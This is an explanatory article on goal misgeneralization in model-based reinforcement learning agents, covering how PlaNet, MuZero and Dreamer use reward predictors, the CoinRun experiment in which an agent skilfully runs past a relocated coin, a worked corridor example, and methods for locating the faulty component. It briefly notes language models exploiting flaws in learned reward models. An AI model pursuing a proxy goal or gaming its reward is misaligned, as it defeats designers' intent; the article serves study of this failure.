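# When a planning agent predicts reward wrongly: false belief or misgeneralized goal?

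## The agent, its reward predictor and the CoinRun result

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent takes in observations (often camera images or video game frames), chooses an action, and from time to time receives a number, the reward, which its designers have tied to success at some task. Training adjusts the agent so that its choices bring in more reward. Many agents are model-free, meaning they learn a fairly direct route from observation to action. Model-based agents first learn how the world responds to their actions, then use that knowledge to compare courses of action before taking one. Hafner (2019), in *Introducing PlaNet*, gives AlphaGo as a familiar example of planning, a Go program that tries out sequences of moves on a fictitious board. AlphaGo had the rules of Go, but where nobody can write the rules down, as with a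 robot that has only a camera, the agent has to learn them from experience.

Some model-based agents have a learned component that estimates how much reward a given state of the world will bring, and they head for states with high estimates. In surroundings that differ systematically from those of training (out of distribution), the estimate can be wrong while the rest of the agent still works. The agent then takes an efficient route to a place that brings no reward. This failure can be described as a false belief about where reward is, or as the agent having learned the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Choosing between these descriptions requires a detailed look at what the faulty component does.

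### The parts of a planning agent

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) gives the classical account, in which a model of the environment has two components. The transition model (or dynamics model) predicts which state follows from a state and an action. The reward model, also called the reward head or reward predictor, predicts the reward for that step. It is usually written r̂, where the hat marks an estimate, while R is the training reward, which the environment actually gives. A planner is a procedure that runs imagined courses of action through these models and picks the one with the most predicted reward. "Imagined" is the field's term and means only "computed by the model instead of observed".

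Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from a state, whereas r̂ predicts the reward for a single step. For example, a state halfway to a prize can have a high value and an immediate reward of zero.

Authors often use "world model" for all the parts of an agent that simulate possible futures, including the reward predictor. Babaeizadeh and Erhan (2021) point out in *Evaluating Design Trade-offs in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a planner strictly needs only predictions of future reward, though in their experiments agents that also learned to predict images generally did better. They also found that more accurate reward prediction sometimes went with worse performance, which they attributed to exploration, since an agent that takes more risks gathers more varied experience. When all the models learned from the same fixed data,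 the ones that fitted the data better usually performed better.

### One decision of PlaNet

PlaNet, the Deep Planning Network, is a good agent to take apart because it has so little in it. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, gave it no value function and no policy network (a network that outputs actions directly). Every action comes out of a search over predicted rewards. They trained it on six simulated control tasks, such as swinging a pole upright or making a cheetah-like figure run, with nothing but camera images to go on. A single decision runs like this:

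1. An encoder turns the images seen so far, together with the actions already taken, into an estimate of the current state. This state is a list of numbers and not a picture. Nobody has assigned meanings to the numbers, but they carry information such as positions and speeds.
2. The planner draws 1,000 candidate action sequences, each 12 steps long, from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.
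3. For each candidate, the transition model predicts the next state, then the state after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. It generates no images along the way, which keeps the computation cheap.
4. The reward predictor reads each imagined state and returns a number. The planner adds these numbers up, without discounting later ones, and the sum is the candidate's score.
5. The planner keeps the 100 candidates with the highest scores, fits a new distribution to them, and draws another 1,000 from that. It does ten rounds in all, so a single action rests on 10,000 imagined sequences.
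6. The agent carries out only the first action of the resulting plan. It takes in the next image and starts again with a fresh distribution.

In symbols, the score of an action sequence is

score = r̂(s₁) + r̂(s₂) + … + r̂(s_H),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the transition model predicts and H is the last step of the plan.

R does not occur in this formula, so when the agent decides, it ranks imagined futures by r̂ alone. If r̂ is too high for some reachable state, the search will tend to find a way there, and a more thorough search will find it more reliably.

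PlaNet's learned parts do well on the tasks it trained on. Hafner and colleagues compared PlaNet on these tasks with the same planner running on the true simulator, which they treat as an estimated upper bound. PlaNet scored 821 against the simulator planner's 850 on the pole task, 951 against 994 on a walking task, and 662 against 656 on the cheetah task. The gap was wider on some others, such as 832 against 964 for an arm reaching for a target. They also list overconfident predictions outside the training distribution among the known difficulties of planning with learned models.

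### Where the predictor's numbers come from

PlaNet learns r̂ by regression. It samples sequences of stored experience, compares the predicted reward at each step with the reward the agent received, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. The reward model is a normal distribution with a variance of one, so maximizing its likelihood amounts to minimizing squared error. The stored experience starts with five episodes of random actions. After every 100 rounds of fitting, PlaNet adds another episode, which it collects by planning with random noise added to its actions.

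So the fit constrains r̂ only in the kinds of state that those episodes reached. In other kinds of state, the network still predicts a reward and the planner still adds it to its sums, but the prediction depends on how the network extends the pattern it has learned.

Like PlaNet, MuZero (Schrittwieser and colleagues) trains its reward predictions on the rewards it has observed. It uses a squared error in board games and cross-entropy in Atari games, where rewards vary a good deal in size. MuZero plans by tree search, which extends the more promising lines of play step by step instead of scoring whole sequences. It used 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari. The search relies on a learned value function and a learned policy as well as on predicted rewards, so if the agent heads for the wrong place, r̂ may not be the cause. MuZero's internal state is also less constrained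 than PlaNet's, because it only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy, whereas PlaNet's must contain enough information to reconstruct the image. MuZero's state could therefore leave out a coin that never affected those three predictions.

Dreamer, a family of agents that descends from PlaNet, differs in when it uses its predictor. In *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the first version, imagined trajectories serve to train a policy, whose objective is the discounted sum of imagined rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the quantity that the policy learns to increase as

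V_t = r̂_t + γ · [(1 − λ) · V(z_{t+1}) + λ · V_{t+1}].

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. V(z_{t+1}) is the value function's estimate for the next imagined state z_{t+1}, V_{t+1} is the same kind of total computed from one step later, and λ sets the mix between the two. Predicted reward enters at every imagined step, and the value function estimates the reward after the last one. When it acts, however, the third version of Dreamer samples each action directly from the policy, without planning or search (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*).

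The difference matters for diagnosis. Correcting r̂ can change a PlaNet agent's next action, but it doesn't change how a trained Dreamer agent acts until someone retrains the policy, because that policy was trained on the old predictions. Calling Dreamer a planning agent is therefore a little loose, although the reward predictor does guide its policy's training.

Recent agents still use a reward predictor. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a Dreamer agent whose policy improves purely inside the world model, with a reward head supplying the rewards for imagined trajectories. The policy therefore depends heavily on r̂, since it receives no new rewards from the real environment while it learns. In such agents, the reward head is normally trained on states estimated from real observations but then used to predict rewards for imagined states. *Perception into Imagination*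 (2026) addresses this mismatch by rolling the model forward along recorded actions, without further observations, and training the head on the resulting states too. This should help when imagined states differ from those estimated from observations, but it doesn't fix a gap in the rewards themselves, because the training targets are still the rewards that the agent collected.

### The other kind of reward model

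The "reward model" used to train chatbots is different from the planning agent's reward predictor. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how language models are usually trained. Developers first train a large network on text, then fine-tune it by model-free reinforcement learning, with a reward function learned from human feedback. Fine-tuning adjusts the language model so that its output scores higher on this function. The function is separate from the language model, which does not use it when choosing what to write.

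A chatbot's reward model serves as R. If it is flawed, training rewards the wrong behavior, and Ngo and colleagues note that language models frequently exploit such flaws by producing text that scores very highly but that human raters dislike. PlaNet's r̂ can be wrong even when R is exactly what the designers wanted.

### What happened in CoinRun

The best-known case of an agent that competently goes to the wrong place comes from CoinRun, a video game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built it for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how many levels an agent must practise on before it can cope with new ones. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must avoid deadly obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so experimenters can have as many as they like.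 Cobbe and colleagues found that agents relied heavily on memorization when they had practised on fewer than 4,000 levels, and some memorization was still noticeable at 16,000.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. In every level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. They then moved the coin to a random accessible spot. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level and often skipped the coin on the way.

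The agent kept its skill on new levels, whereas one that had merely memorized its training levels, without learning the game, should have died or got stuck. But it had lost, or had never had, any strong tendency to go to the coin. During training, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned exactly the same reward, so nothing in the agent's experience distinguished the two goals.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the training levels. Changing just 2% of levels made the agents go for the coin far more reliably in the test, and more randomization helped further. The researchers separately counted how often agents died or got stuck, so that they didn't mistake a lack of skill for pursuit of the wrong goal. The 2% figure is encouraging, but it may not hold in other settings. In a maze version, where the agent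 was a mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner, they spread the cheese over a larger and larger region of that corner during training. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

A coin at a random spot often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent that ignored coins would still run into many of them, and the test scores need to be compared with a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agent missed it somewhat less often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The replication also shows the standard agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind the agent.

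*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examines why agents trained on CoinRun failed to ask for help before making a mistake. Its findings suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports goal misgeneralization outside CoinRun too, in procedurally generated grid worlds where agents were trained with domain randomization, a standard method that draws training environments at random. Methods that choose training environments by regret, meaning the shortfall from the best achievable reward, were more robust there.

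None of this is direct evidence about reward predictors, because the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues was model-free. They trained it with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which produces an actor that picks actions and a critic, which is a value function. The actor and the critic go wrong in different ways. The agent has no transition model and no planner, and no part of it predicts the reward of a single step. CoinRun is an example of a pattern in which two features always coincide in training, a test separates them, and the agent skilfully follows the one that is not rewarded.

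It is still reasonable to expect the same problem in an agent that does have a reward predictor. If every reward of 10 arrived when the agent was touching both a coin and a wall, regression on those rewards cannot determine which of the two was worth 10.

### The corridor

A small constructed example makes this exact. Nobody trained the agent in it, and the numbers are plain arithmetic. Call it the corridor. An agent stands in a narrow passage and can step left or right. It has a perfect transition model, a planner that always finds the best plan, and a reward predictor of the simplest possible form:

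r̂ = a · (touching coin) + b · (touching end wall).

Each bracket equals 1 if the contact occurs and 0 otherwise. The agent has to learn the weights a and b. R is 10 for touching the coin and 0 for touching the wall, and an episode ends at the first contact with either.

In training the coin always lay against the end wall, so the agent touched both at once and received 10. Regression on those rewards demands that

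a + b = 10

and demands nothing else. The pair a = 10, b = 0 matches R. The pair a = 0, b = 10 is wrong about everything that matters, and yet it fits the training data perfectly, as does every pair in between. No amount of further training in the same corridor would tell them apart.

In the test the coin lies three steps to the left and the end wall is six steps to the right. The agent is frozen, which means that its learned parts no longer change. Its planner discounts by 0.95 per step, so that a reward three steps away counts for 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 of its face value and a reward six steps away for 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735. (The discount belongs to the corridor. PlaNet has none, and its planner would simply prefer the larger of a and b.) As the episode ends at the first contact, only two plans are worth comparing:

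| Weights | Left, to the coin | Right, to the wall | The agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 0 | 8.57 | 0 | left |
| a = 5, b = 5 | 4.29 | 3.68 | left |
| a ≈ 4.62, b ≈ 5.38 | 3.96 | 3.96 | either way |
| a = 2, b = 8 | 1.71 | 5.88 | right |

With a = 2 and b = 8, the agent takes the shortest route to the wall, walking six steps, and collects nothing. Going left would have been worth 8.57 under the true reward. The transition model's predictions were correct, and the planner correctly picked the plan with the higher predicted total.

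The agent switches plans where the two tie, at a · 0.95³ = b · 0.95⁶. Substituting 10 − b for a gives b = 10 / (1 + 0.95³), or about 5.38. The predictor therefore need not be wildly wrong about the wall to send the agent the wrong way, since b only has to exceed a by about 17% to offset the wall being three steps further away. Below that point, the error doesn't show in the agent's behaviour. An agent with a = b = 5 undervalues the coin by half but still goes to it, so its behaviour in this test looks faultless. If the wall were two steps away instead of six, the same agent would go to the wall.

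Training might produce 2 and 8 instead of 5 and 5 if the network registers the wall more strongly than the coin. Suppose that gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with both weights at zero. (The third Dreamer also starts the output weights of its reward predictor at zero, because large random predictions slowed early learning.) If both features register equally, each correction moves a and b by the same amount, and they finish at 5 each. But a network rarely registers two features with equal strength. Suppose it registers contact with the coin as 1 and contact with the wall as 2, perhaps because a wall fills more of the image. The prediction during training is then u · 1 + v · 2, where u and v are the weights being learned. Each correction moves v twice as far as u, and learning stops at u = 2 and v = 4, so the coin contributes 2 to the prediction and the wall contributes 8.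 Doubling how strongly the wall registers is therefore enough to produce the failing agent, even with no error in the training rewards. This fits the expectation of Langosco and colleagues that learned proxies tend to use features that are simpler or that the network's built-in biases favour.

The corridor also suggests why a few altered levels could have such a large effect. If the agent touches a coin placed away from the wall in a single training level, the reward of 10 adds the equation a = 10, so b has to be 0. One such level would be sufficient for this two-weight predictor, given enough training to fit it. A real network has far more than two weights, and the 2% of altered levels in CoinRun changed a policy, not a reward predictor. The two cases are alike only in that a training set that separates the coin from the wall, even occasionally, contains information that the original lacked.

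## Checking that the reward predictor is what failed

In the corridor, the reward predictor is at fault by construction, since everything else in the agent is perfect. A real agent that runs past a coin may have a different fault. Its transition model might predict that there is no coin to the left, or its value function might rate the right-hand side too highly. Its planner might not look far enough ahead: PlaNet scores plans of 12 steps, so a coin 20 steps away adds nothing to any score. From the outside, all these agents look the same. Finding the fault means measuring the parts separately, in this order:

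1. Compare r̂ with R on real test states.
2. Compare them again on states that the transition model imagined.
3. Compare the transition model's predicted states with the states that really follow.
4. Compare the value function with the reward that the agent really goes on to collect.
5. Replace one part at a time with the true one and see whether the behaviour recovers.

The comparisons only find errors, and an error may not affect what the agent does. For instance, the corridor agent with a = b = 5 still goes to the coin. Showing that an error caused the behaviour requires a replacement.

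### Predicted and actual reward on real states

An experimenter can compare r̂ with R by running test episodes and recording both at every step. On its own, the failing corridor agent (a = 2, b = 8) only ever reaches the wall, where r̂ is 8 and R is 0. That error alone would not have sent it to the wall, because an agent that predicted 8 at the wall but 10 at the coin would still go left to the coin (8.57 against 5.88). The experimenter therefore also has to steer the agent to the coin, where r̂ is 2 and R is 10.

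The same measurement on training levels gives a baseline. *DreamSmooth* (2023) plots the rewards that DreamerV3, the third Dreamer, predicted over an evaluation episode against the true ones. The predictor missed many sparse rewards (ones that arrive rarely), even though the environment had not changed. The suggested cause is the squared-error loss. Suppose a reward of 10 arrives at step 50 and the network predicts it at step 51. The squared error is 100 at each of those steps, or 200 in total, whereas predicting zero throughout gives only 100. A network that can't predict the exact step therefore gets a lower loss by predicting zero. So if r̂ is near zero at the coin in the test, it may have been near zero there in training too, in which case the change of surroundings didn't cause the error.

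One can map r̂ over the whole space if it is small enough. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) did this with DreamerV2 and PlaNet in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. The agents controlled a jointed arm that could reach either of two targets, one worth 4 and the other 2. The researchers then cut the better target's reward to 1 and let the agents gather new experience only near that target. Almost everywhere else, the agents should now have headed for the other target, but neither learned to do so. The parts of these agents kept changing with new data, so they are not a direct model of the frozen corridor agent.

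The maps of DreamerV2's r̂ showed that two different faults caused the poor adaptation. When the agent kept its old experience, r̂ stayed too high at the devalued target. If the researchers instead cleared that experience when the reward changed, r̂ became correct at the devalued target but completely wrong elsewhere, because the network had forgotten the rewards it was no longer trained on. Measuring r̂ only where the reward had changed would have missed this second fault.

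A wrong r̂ doesn't by itself show that the reward head failed, because the head receives only what the encoder passes on. If the encoder leaves the coin out of the internal state, no reward head could predict the coin's reward. This is a real possibility, given the findings of Trinh and colleagues about the CoinRun agent's internal state. One way to check is to hold the encoder fixed and train a new reward head on labelled test states. If the new head learns to predict the coin's reward correctly, the information was available and the old head didn't use it.

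### The same comparison on imagined states

The planner applies r̂ to imagined states, so r̂ can be accurate on every real state and still mislead the planner. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, demonstrated this with Shooter, a simplified video game in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot gives a reward of −1, a hit gives 10 and a bullseye gives 20. The explosion on the screen shows whether a hit was a bullseye.

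The transition model in this experiment predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around it in the current one. If the patch is too small to include the bullet under the target, the model draws a damaged explosion. The real game never produces such an image, so real experience can't determine its reward. A reward function could give it any number and still be perfectly accurate on every state the game can reach.

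Talvitie wrote a perfect reward function by hand that checked for the right explosions in the right places. When the patch was too small, planning with this function failed, even after Talvitie trained the transition model on its own imagined states to keep its predictions stable. Planning with a reward predictor trained only on real states also did poorly. Talvitie then trained a reward predictor on imagined states, using the actual rewards from the corresponding steps as targets. With that predictor, the agent did about as well as a planner with a perfect model.

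Talvitie also proved a bound on the damage. Let s_t be the real state at step t and z_t the imagined state at the same step, after the same actions. If the environment is deterministic and the imagined actions don't depend on the states along the way, the expected error in the predicted value is at most

Σ_t γ^(t−1) · E|R(s_t, a_t) − r̂(z_t, a_t)|,

where a_t is the action at step t and E is an average over the situations and action sequences in question. Talvitie calls this the hallucinated reward error. A more traditional bound adds up r̂'s error on real states and a penalty for every wrong imagined state, and it is never tighter than this one. The new bound has no separate term for the transition model, so a wrong imagined state does no harm as long as r̂ still gives the right number for it.

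This is the quantity to measure, by replaying the actions of a test episode through the transition model and comparing r̂ at each imagined step with R at the matching real one. If the error is large but r̂ is accurate on real states, the transition model and the reward predictor are mismatched. In Shooter, blaming either part alone would be arbitrary, since a larger patch would have fixed the failure, and training the reward predictor on the damaged images did fix it.

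Talvitie's model predicted pixels, whereas PlaNet and Dreamer predict compact internal states, but the mismatch remains. *Perception into Imagination* addresses it by also training the reward head on imagined states, which is much the same as Talvitie's remedy from eight years earlier.

In other cases the transition model is at fault, even though the behaviour looks like a reward error. For example, the corridor agent could have the correct weights, a = 10 and b = 0, so that r̂ is correct at both the coin and the wall, but a flawed transition model. In training, the agent always touched the coin when it reached the end wall, so a model that predicts contact with the coin at the right-hand end, wherever the coin really is, fits the training data perfectly. In the test, this model predicts a coin six steps to the right and none to the left. The planner therefore scores going right at 7.35 and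 going left at 0, and the agent walks to the wall and collects nothing, just as it did with weights of 2 and 8.

### The transition model's own predictions

The experimenter can catch that fault by comparing what the transition model predicted with what followed. If the agent can turn internal states back into images, they can look for the coin in the predicted image. Otherwise, they can compare the predicted internal state with the one the encoder computes from the real image.

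Average prediction error is a poor guide to whether the reward predictor failed. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) recorded it for successful and failed plans in Push-T, a block-pushing task, at four levels of increasing distribution shift. Errors grew with the shift, but those of successful and failed plans largely overlapped even when the shift was strong. Misplacing a small coin changes the plan but adds less to the error than predicting the wrong colour for a wall, which may not affect the plan at all. It is more useful to check whether the model correctly predicts the things that earn reward.

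The transition model may also be less accurate after the reward is moved. *AnyGoal* (2026) reports that world models have difficulty with new goals that recombine states and actions, even when training covered the states and the actions separately. For example, an agent that almost always ran right has seen most of the level and has sometimes stepped left, but it may have little experience of stepping left near the end wall.

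*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) tracks a trained DreamerV3 agent's errors in predicting both observations and rewards. While the agent performed a task, the researchers abruptly changed parts of the simulation and plotted both errors over time. A jump in only the reward error suggests that r̂ failed, but if both errors jump, the plot doesn't settle whether r̂ is at fault.

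MuZero's internal states can't be checked directly because they are only loosely constrained, so there is no correct state to compare them with. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) instead measured the combined output of the transition and reward parts. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward that the learned model predicted with the total that the real environment gave. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all deterministic environments, and saved copies of each agent during training.

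For the agents' own policies, the predictions were almost exact over short stretches and got worse over longer ones, up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The researchers then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the prediction error. This pattern held in all three environments and at different stages of training, and it seemed to grow stronger as training went on. Predictions from early copies of an agent were also inaccurate for that agent's later, better policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This was less evident in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

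He and colleagues also tested how this affects planning. They removed the learned policy that normally guides MuZero's search and replaced the value function with random playouts in the learned model, so that success depended on that model. In Cart Pole, the search still worked somewhat, but much worse than with the true model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

These environments were the same in the test as in training, and an unusual sequence of actions was enough to make the predictions inaccurate. In a CoinRun-like test, going back for a skipped coin is something the agent never did in training, so the predictions may be least accurate on the path the experimenter needs to examine. We can't tell from the study whether the errors came from the reward part or the transition part, and He and colleagues warn against extending the result to other kinds of model-based agent.

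### The value function

For Dreamer and MuZero, researchers can check the value function by comparing a state's estimated value with the discounted reward the agent actually collects from that state onward. This step doesn't apply to PlaNet, which has no value function.

A value function can be wrong even when the reward predictions behind it are right. Wan and colleagues built simple agents that kept a separate number for every square of a grid, then tested them on the same kind of change, in which one target was devalued and the agents got new experience only near it. Two of the agents learned the same kind of one-step model of rewards and transitions. One updated the values of randomly chosen squares and adapted. The other updated only the value of the square it was on, so its values for the rest of the grid stayed out of date. In tests that started anywhere on the grid, it mostly moved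 back and forth and collected no reward. Wan and colleagues believe a similar weakness is partly why MuZero adapted poorly to a local change of reward in *The LoCA Regret* (2020).

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of problem in MuZero itself. They gave trained agents the true simulator and switched the planner to breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn without using the learned policy. The value function was then the only learned part still in use, and performance collapsed. They concluded that the value function's estimates are probably least reliable for actions the policy rarely takes, the same actions for which He and colleagues found the largest errors in the learned model.

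### Putting in the true parts

In the corridor with weights 2 and 8, replacing r̂ with R makes the agent go left at once. Replacing the transition model makes no difference, because it was already perfect. With the transition model that always predicts a coin at the end wall, replacing r̂ with R does not make the agent turn left, because R applied to the imagined states still favours the right-hand side. Only a true transition model does.

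For many agents, nobody can apply R to an imagined state, because the state is just a list of numbers. An experimenter with a copy of the simulator can instead run each candidate plan in the copy, encode the resulting images and score them with r̂. This replaces only the transition model. The experimenter can then score the same plans by the simulator's own rewards, which replaces the reward predictor as well. If the planner chooses the wall under the first scoring and the coin under the second, the fault lies in r̂ or in the encoder that supplies its input.

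With a Dreamer agent, the experimenter also has to retrain the policy in imagination after each replacement, before looking at the behaviour. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes such a procedure, though its purpose is adaptation. When the dynamics change, a DreamerV3 agent updates only its transition model, while its encoder and reward predictor stay frozen. If the agent recovers, its reward predictor was good enough for the task.

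Hamrick and colleagues ran MuZero's usual tree search on the true simulator, which replaced the model's transition and reward predictions together. This raised scores by a median of only about 2 percentage points across their environments. In Ms. Pacman, a maze game with ghosts to avoid, the score more than doubled with the largest search, but the simulator also gave the search information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

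They also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of the same game, then tested them on unfamiliar mazes. The simulator helped, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, and they fell when the search became very large. Because the simulator supplied the true transitions and rewards, the remaining errors had to come from the value function and the learned policy, so correcting r̂ would not have been enough in these agents.

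The table shows the main patterns. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the states that matter for the choice, such as contact with the coin or with the wall.

| r̂ on real states | r̂ on imagined states | Transition model | What restores the behaviour | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | right | true reward | reward predictor, or the encoder before it |
| right | wrong | wrong | true transition model; sometimes r̂ retrained on imagined states | transition model, or its fit with r̂ |
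| wrong | wrong | wrong | only both replacements together | both parts |
| right | right | right | corrected value function or policy | value function or policy |
| right | right | right | longer or wider search | planner |

Only the top row clearly raises the question of whether the agent has a false belief or a wrong goal, and only if the encoder has passed on information about the coin. In the second row, the agent mispredicts what will happen, and few people would call that error a goal.

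### The CoinRun agent's actor and critic

The table treats each part as either right or wrong, but two parts can also be wrong in different ways. Langosco and colleagues found this in their CoinRun agent. The agent has no reward predictor, so they compared its value function (the critic) with its actor.

They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also computed how strongly each pixel affected the estimate, and found that the end wall's pixels affected it at least as strongly as the coin's. This measurement is weaker evidence, and they acknowledge that the coin might still matter somewhat.

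Next they made the end wall passable. An actor that followed the critic's estimates would stop at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. The actor instead went through and kept moving right every time it reached the wall (n = 114), although the critic's estimate was highest on the near side. The actor's behaviour fits the goal "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", but neither fits "get the coin".

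The actor and critic extrapolated differently once the wall no longer stopped the agent, even though they share the network that processes the image and trained on the same episodes, and the actor learned from the critic's estimates. "The agent's goal" may therefore have no single location, and an investigator who infers it from one part could get a different answer from another. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch could produce goal misgeneralization even in an agent whose critic had learned the true values.

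The same could happen in a Dreamer agent. Suppose its r̂ is too high at the wall and the agent runs to the wall. The error in r̂ may not be the cause, because the policy may just have learned to run right. In that case, the agent would run past a passable wall. PlaNet is less prone to such a mismatch between r̂ and behavior because its planner ranks plans by r̂ directly.

### Recent tests on planning agents

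The most direct experiment would be to freeze a Dreamer- or MuZero-type agent, move the rewarded object, and measure each part of the agent in turn. No such test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published, so the case for a faulty reward predictor in these agents is an inference from how they work and from related experiments.

*CausalDreamer* (2026) comes fairly close to this check. It tests planning after a change of background, object or maze layout, and compares a modified world model with the pretrained original. On a pushing task with a changed object, the modified model scored 0.222 and the original scored 0.005, which is about the level of random actions. With changed maze layouts, the modified model did worse than the original on all three tasks. In entirely new environments, neither model planned meaningfully better than chance. These scores measure the whole agent, so they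 show that planning failed but not which part caused the failure.

In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) put a world-model agent in CoinRun. They moved it from easy levels to harder ones with new enemies, but kept the coin at the end. Their world model has separate adjustable factors for changes in the images, rewards and transitions. This could make it useful for a test in which the coin is moved, but the factors estimate what has changed in the environment, which is not quite the same as identifying the part whose error misled the agent.

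*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) provides the most direct recent sign of a problem in a reward model. Its agent plans with a reward model learned from human preferences. When two cues in the environment changed at the same time, the reward model could no longer reliably guide any candidate plan. For small shifts, the proposed remedy is to update the world model and the reward model together, using a few new real-world examples and preferences. This may well repair the agent, but because it changes both models at once, it doesn't show which one had failed.

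## What the published definitions say about the case

Suppose the checks put the fault in the reward predictor, as they would for the corridor agent with a = 2 and b = 8. Such a failure is usually called goal misgeneralization, but we can't use that label to decide whether the agent has a false belief or a wrong goal, even though the name suggests a wrong goal. Three published definitions are precise enough to apply to the corridor clause by clause. All three cover the failing agent, but they also cover an agent that has a perfect reward predictor and is only mistaken about where the coin is.

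### An agent or a device

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" when the environment changes in some way after training and the agent then gets little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", which they write as R′. The corridor agent meets each condition. The coin has moved, and the agent collects a reward of 0 when 10 was available. It takes the shortest route to the end wall, as it would if it were rewarded for touching walls.

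The low-reward condition separates this failure from reward misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent scores well while behaving badly. In the corridor, R rewards the coin, as intended, and the agent scores poorly under R.

To make "capably" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's trajectory τ, the sequence of states it passes through and actions it takes. The method comes from earlier work by one of them, Laurent Orseau. An "agent", in this technical sense, chooses its actions to obtain some reward. A "device" follows a fixed rule from observation to action, as a thermostat does. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is a weighted average, which they call a mixture:

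p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) · p_agt(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) · p_dev(τ | d)

The first sum runs over candidate reward functions R and the second over candidate devices d. The weights η express how plausible each candidate is in advance, and p(τ | R) or p(τ | d) is the probability that the candidate would produce trajectory τ. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its test trajectories.

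Langosco and colleagues computed both mixtures for walks on a 20 × 20 grid. Every accessible square was a candidate goal. The candidate devices reacted only to the type of square in front of them, and both kinds of candidate sometimes took a random step. The researchers didn't train a network for this. They generated four kinds of walk by rule, each meant to imitate a policy trained to reach a goal in a fixed place:

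| Walk | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy walks to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy walks to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders at random unless it meets the path it memorized | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy walks to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation. For the walk to the old place, the gap of 15.9 corresponds to a factor of about eight million in favour of the agent explanation, if the logarithms are natural. For the wandering policy, the device explanation is slightly better, so that case counts as a capability failure by this calculation. The corridor agent resembles the policy in the second row because it also walks efficiently to where reward used to be.

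The bare corridor is too simple for this test, though, because a straight walk to the right is weak evidence. Take two candidate goals, the coin and the wall, and two devices, "always step left" and "always step right", with equal weights. Let each candidate take a random step with probability ε, and average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, as Langosco and colleagues do. With only two actions, a candidate that favours stepping right does so with probability 1 − ε/2. Its average probability of taking six steps right in a row, (1 − ε/2)⁶, is about 0.283, while a candidate that favours stepping left produces the same walk with an average probability of about 0.002. The agent and device mixtures therefore tie, each giving the walk a probability of exactly 1/7. If every square in the corridor counts as a possible goal, the agent mixture divides its weight among more goals, and the device mixture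 gives the walk a higher probability.

Adding one bend to the passage is enough to change this. If the passage runs three steps to the right and then three steps up, and the agent has four actions, it still takes six steps to reach the wall. A device that reacts only to whether the square ahead is open or blocked can't go right in the first stretch and up in the second, because the square ahead is open in both. With the same two goals, p_agt is now about 0.095 and p_dev about 0.0002, so the formal definition applies, as the verbal one did.

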